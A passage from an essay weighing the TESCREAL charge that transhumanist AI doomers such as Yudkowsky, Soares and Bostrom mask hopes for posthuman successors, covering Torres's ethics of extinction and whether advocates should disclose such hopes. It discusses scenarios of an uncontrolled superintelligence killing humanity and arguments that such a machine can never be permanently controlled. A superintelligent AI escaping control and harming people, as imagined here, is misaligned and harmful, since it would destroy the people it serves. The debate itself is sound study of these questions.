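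They also point to people who belong to several of the seven groups, to a preoccupation with IQ, and to billionaires such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel who have funded these causes, and they quote offensive statements by leading figures. Torres had found one of the worst, a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, told the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* describes the email. Bostrom apologised for it in January 2023.

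The history supports the claim about the race to build AGI quite well, because people who feared superintelligence helped to create two of the companies now trying to build it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, and Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

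The link to eugenics is much weaker evidence of what transhumanists want today. Huxley described transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which is not a call to replace humanity. The eugenicists of his time wanted to decide who should have children, whereas More defends "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body or leave it alone. Bostrom's email is evidence of prejudice, but it has no bearing on whether he would welcome human extinction.

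Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on grounds that don't depend on anyone's ideology. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because engineers test a system against a defined use and AGI has none. They want researchers to build systems for specific purposes instead. On this point they are closer to Yudkowsky than to the accelerationists, since he also thinks the builders have no way of knowing whether their machine is safe.

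### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks why it would be bad for a superintelligence to kill everyone. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, much as philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short, but people disagree about how to judge Being Extinct.

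What Torres calls equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, and that the state of being extinct makes it no better or worse. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because it destroys the future, however it happens. Pro-extinctionists think extinction would be better than humanity continuing, because people suffer so much or do so much harm to nature, though almost all of them oppose killing anyone. The views agree that extinction by massacre would be bad, but they disagree about an extinction in which nobody suffers.

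| What the superintelligence does | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Most pro-extinctionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Terrible, because of the suffering and the deaths | Terrible, and the lost future is usually the larger part | The killing is terrible, but the empty world is an improvement |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad only if death harms the person who dies | Very bad | Cutting lives short is bad, but the empty world is an improvement |
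| Persuades everyone, by good arguments, to have no children | Not bad | Very bad | Good |

On further-loss views, the lost future can outweigh everything else, as it does in "Astronomical Waste", even if humanity would never have settled space. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan, who calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion people would still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and hundred-year lifespans.

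Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but that does not make Torres less worried about a violent extinction. People facing extinction could not comfort each other, as people in other disasters can, with the thought that it isn't the end of the world, and knowing this might cause a despair that ordinary catastrophes do not.

The definition of "human" matters most for the further-loss views. Bostrom defines humanity by his old phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. By these definitions, a superintelligence with sufficient moral status could kill all eight billion of us without causing "human extinction". Torres thinks this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder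 of everyone. Two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction even if one of them is working to replace our species.

Torres writes in the paper that many people seem to worry that the machine would not be worthy of the name "human", and adds in a note that one might class some versions of transhumanism and longtermism as pro-extinctionist. This implies that some of those who warn about AI object only to a successor they consider unworthy and would accept a better one, but Torres stops just short of an accusation and names nobody.

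### The review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A few months later Torres did name two people, Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of the book in Truthdig, Torres accuses them of hiding a transhumanist aim from their readers. Torres also distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out whether or not anything succeeds it, from final extinction, in which our species dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, but readers will assume they mean both.

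As evidence of this aim, Torres quotes a footnote in a 2024 report from MIRI. In it, MIRI says it would be "tragic" if humanity never built machines smarter than itself, but that it wants people to build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Torres contrasts this with a passage in the book that reminds readers that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence, which most people would take to mean never building it.

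Torres overstates the case in several places. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", since the aim in the footnote is only for "someday" and they are campaigning for a worldwide ban. Torres also accuses them of leaving a condition out of their title, but they state it in the book. MIRI itself published the footnote, so the aim is not secret, though someone who reads only the book might not discover it.

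Torres nevertheless agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence beyond anyone's control would probably kill everyone by default, though Torres doesn't think anybody is close to building one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction the default outcome rather than a certain one, because they believe people could in principle learn to build a safe superintelligence. Torres considers extinction certain if anyone ever builds one, calling annihilation "the inevitable outcome", and wants a permanent ban.

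Torres bases this certainty on Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a machine that keeps rewriting itself to perpetual motion. The comparison is too strong, because perpetual motion is physically impossible, while nothing prevents the risk from shrinking with each rewrite. If the risk shrinks fast enough, the chance that the machine stays safe forever remains above zero, by the same mathematics as Moravec's argument about a growing culture. Yampolskiy may still be right that nobody will achieve permanent control.

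The review is also hard to reconcile with Torres's own ethics. On an equivalence view, there would be nothing bad about *Homo sapiens* fading away if people freely chose to have posthuman children and no one suffered or died early. Torres could reply that the change would not be free, and the review does say that posthumans would sideline people and eventually eliminate them. Torres could instead value our species for its own sake, which is a further-loss view. In the paper, Torres admits to some sympathy for one such view, called "humanism".

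### Whom the charge fits

A few successionists say openly that they would accept worthy machines in humanity's place. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, published *The Artilect War* in 2005. He predicted a war between Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, and Terrans, who would fight to stop them, and he expected billions of people to die. He sided with the Cosmists, with misgivings, even though he thought the machines might wipe humanity out. The charge fits him, since he warned of extinction and was openly prepared to accept it.

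The views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, are known mostly through other people's accounts. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a late-night argument at a party in which Page told Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused him of being "specieist". Musk has often repeated the story, but he has also competed with Google for years. By Tegmark's account, Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. That may make him a successionist, but he did not warn of extinction, so he can't be accused of warning of it insincerely.

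Yudkowsky is the most difficult case, and Torres's best evidence comes from Yudkowsky's recorded conversations. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism did not concern him: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He told Daniel Faggella, whom Torres describes as an outright extinctionist, that he would "ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun. He also insisted that nobody faces this choice. Torres writes that Yudkowsky would make the trade-off "happily", but Yudkowsky did not say that.

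In a third conversation, Yudkowsky saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without any improvement to their brains. But he questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared the ordinary child to a "crippled" one. Of his remarks, this comes closest to eugenics. A rule against having ordinary children would kill nobody, but *Homo sapiens* would end within a generation or so of ageless people, and enforcing the rule would take from parents the freedom that More defends. Torres also emphasizes Yudkowsky's suggestion that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Yudkowsky began that sentence with "maybe", and seems to have meant that everyone would by then be living elsewhere or inside computers.

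The charge partly fits Yudkowsky. He would accept a world without *Homo sapiens*, and in an extreme hypothetical he would sacrifice everyone's life for such a world. But he does not welcome the extinction he warns of, because he expects that the machine causing it would have no worthwhile goals. Torres attributes all these views to Soares too, though all the remarks are Yudkowsky's.

Bostrom's hopes are more personal. He called a 2008 paper "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", and the blissful posthuman who writes his "Letter from Utopia" is the reader's possible future self. These are hopes of becoming posthuman, not of being replaced by posthumans. Bostrom's definition of humanity would allow replacement, but Häggström, a severe critic of his, accepts that he doesn't want it. The charge fits him only in the sense that he would not mind if our species ended because everybody had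 chosen to change.

More would presumably not mind either, but he rejects the extinction warning, so he cannot be using it as a cover. He has complained for years that critics misrepresent transhumanists. In a 2009 reply to the philosopher Don Ihde, he objected that transhumanism aims at continual improvement rather than perfection or paradise, and at freedom over one's own body rather than turning bodies into machines. He wrote this long before the acronym TESCREAL existed, but his objection also applies to Gebru and Torres, who describe the whole TESCREAL bundle as utopian. It is less convincing as a defense of Bostrom, who titled his letter "Letter from Utopia".

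The charge does not fit other people in the dispute, who want humans to remain. Goertzel said so in 2010, even though he hopes to become superhuman himself. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has organised several of the best-known public warnings. He firmly opposes replacement, and Torres borrowed the phrase "digital eugenics" from him. Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity would either fade away after giving rise to digital intelligence or merge with it, and he preferred to merge.

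### Replies to the critics

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with links to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed, so that anyone who accepts one of the seven views appears to accept them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being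 transhumanists.

The acronym TESCREAL helps explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen, unlike Torres, would both regard a future without superintelligence as a loss, but it doesn't help a government choose between their policies. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) concedes that effective altruism and the study of existential risk are not monolithic, but argues that a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism dominates the study of existential risk. It also objects that Bostrom's idea of existential catastrophe would cover even a fair and sustainable society without major technological progress. This narrower criticism is easier to defend because it concerns one influential idea and doesn't require anyone to share a hidden aim.

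Brennan also argues that Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation would kill premature babies and other people who need machines to survive, though Brennan allows that Torres may not mean it so literally. This is a fair objection to Torres's proposals, but it can't refute Torres's criticism of transhumanists, any more than Yudkowsky's hopes for posthumans can refute his warning. Brennan's argument about enforcement is stronger. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for being willing to risk nuclear war to stop AI, but supports a moratorium too, and Brennan does not see how anyone could enforce one without some threat of force.

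The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, defends the study of existential risk in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review of two books. Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* argues that transhumanists and radical environmentalists both look forward to a world without us. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future, including the study of existential risk. Ćirković replies to Becker that no future, good or bad, is possible unless people manage such risks. That is true, but a critic can accept it and still think that the researchers are worrying about the wrong risks.

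Ćirković argues against Kirsch that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds and lizards live alongside mammals. He says that most living transhumanists do not regard the extinction of ordinary humans as necessary, unavoidable or desirable, though he gives no figures. His examples show that coexistence is possible, but the southern marsupials in Moravec's story fared worse. He also uses the argument to dismiss fears of AI as "unsupported nonsense". It does not justify that dismissal, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on any law that new species must replace old ones.

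Ćirković unintentionally gives Torres some support. He says that even if the transhumanist path led to a world without beings of our form, it need not be "the world without our values". He also approvingly quotes Hanson's view that future AIs will be "literally our descendants", whom we should not fight just because they are strange. Neither statement would do much to reassure a reader who fears the end of *Homo sapiens*. But Ćirković publishes his view openly and thinks the alarm about AI is mistaken, so he too does not fit the picture of a transhumanist who hides his hopes behind a warning.

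The motives of people who warn about superintelligence don't settle whether it would kill everyone. They matter more when listeners can't judge the argument themselves and have to decide whom to trust. Yudkowsky's motives arguably make him more credible, because he wants a posthuman future and thinks superintelligence could bring it about, which gives him good reason to hope that building one is safe. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who takes the TESCREAL criticism seriously, writes in Prospect that both doomers and accelerationists sincerely believe what they say.

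### Whether to disclose transhumanist hopes

A transhumanist who warns a parliament that superintelligence could cause human extinction may also hope for posthumans. The best argument for telling the parliament about that hope is that "extinction" is ambiguous, as Torres describes. Members of the parliament will think of their grandchildren, while she may mean the loss of all intelligent life that began on Earth. Religious groups and trade unions have joined campaigns to keep humans in charge, and they could reasonably feel deceived if they learned later that an ally saw the campaign as a step towards replacing humans. The magazine Arc told its readers that Yudkowsky and Soares would ultimately like someone to create a safe superintelligence, but it cited Torres's review when it raised the subject.

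There are also good reasons for leaving such hopes out. An astronomer who reports an incoming asteroid doesn't have to mention that he would like to live on Mars. Talk of uploaded minds might also lead an audience to ignore a danger that exists whatever the speaker wants, and Amodei avoided the subject for a similar reason. And a duty to disclose would have to apply to everybody. Accelerationists would have to describe their posthuman hopes, company leaders would have to disclose their shares, and critics would have to describe the society they want instead, as Torres already does.

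The duty is stronger for warnings of "extinction" than for warnings that "everyone dies", which means the same to a transhumanist as to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore chose a clearer title than "human extinction" would have been. A speaker who prefers "extinction" can remove most of the ambiguity by adding that she means the deaths of the people now alive.

Disclosure matters most when an advocate asks for a law, because her hopes affect how long she wants it to last. Torres and Yudkowsky could both support a treaty that bans superintelligence today. If engineers later claimed to have a safe design, Yudkowsky might want to lift the ban, while Torres would want to keep it. A government should know this before it signs the treaty on their advice.
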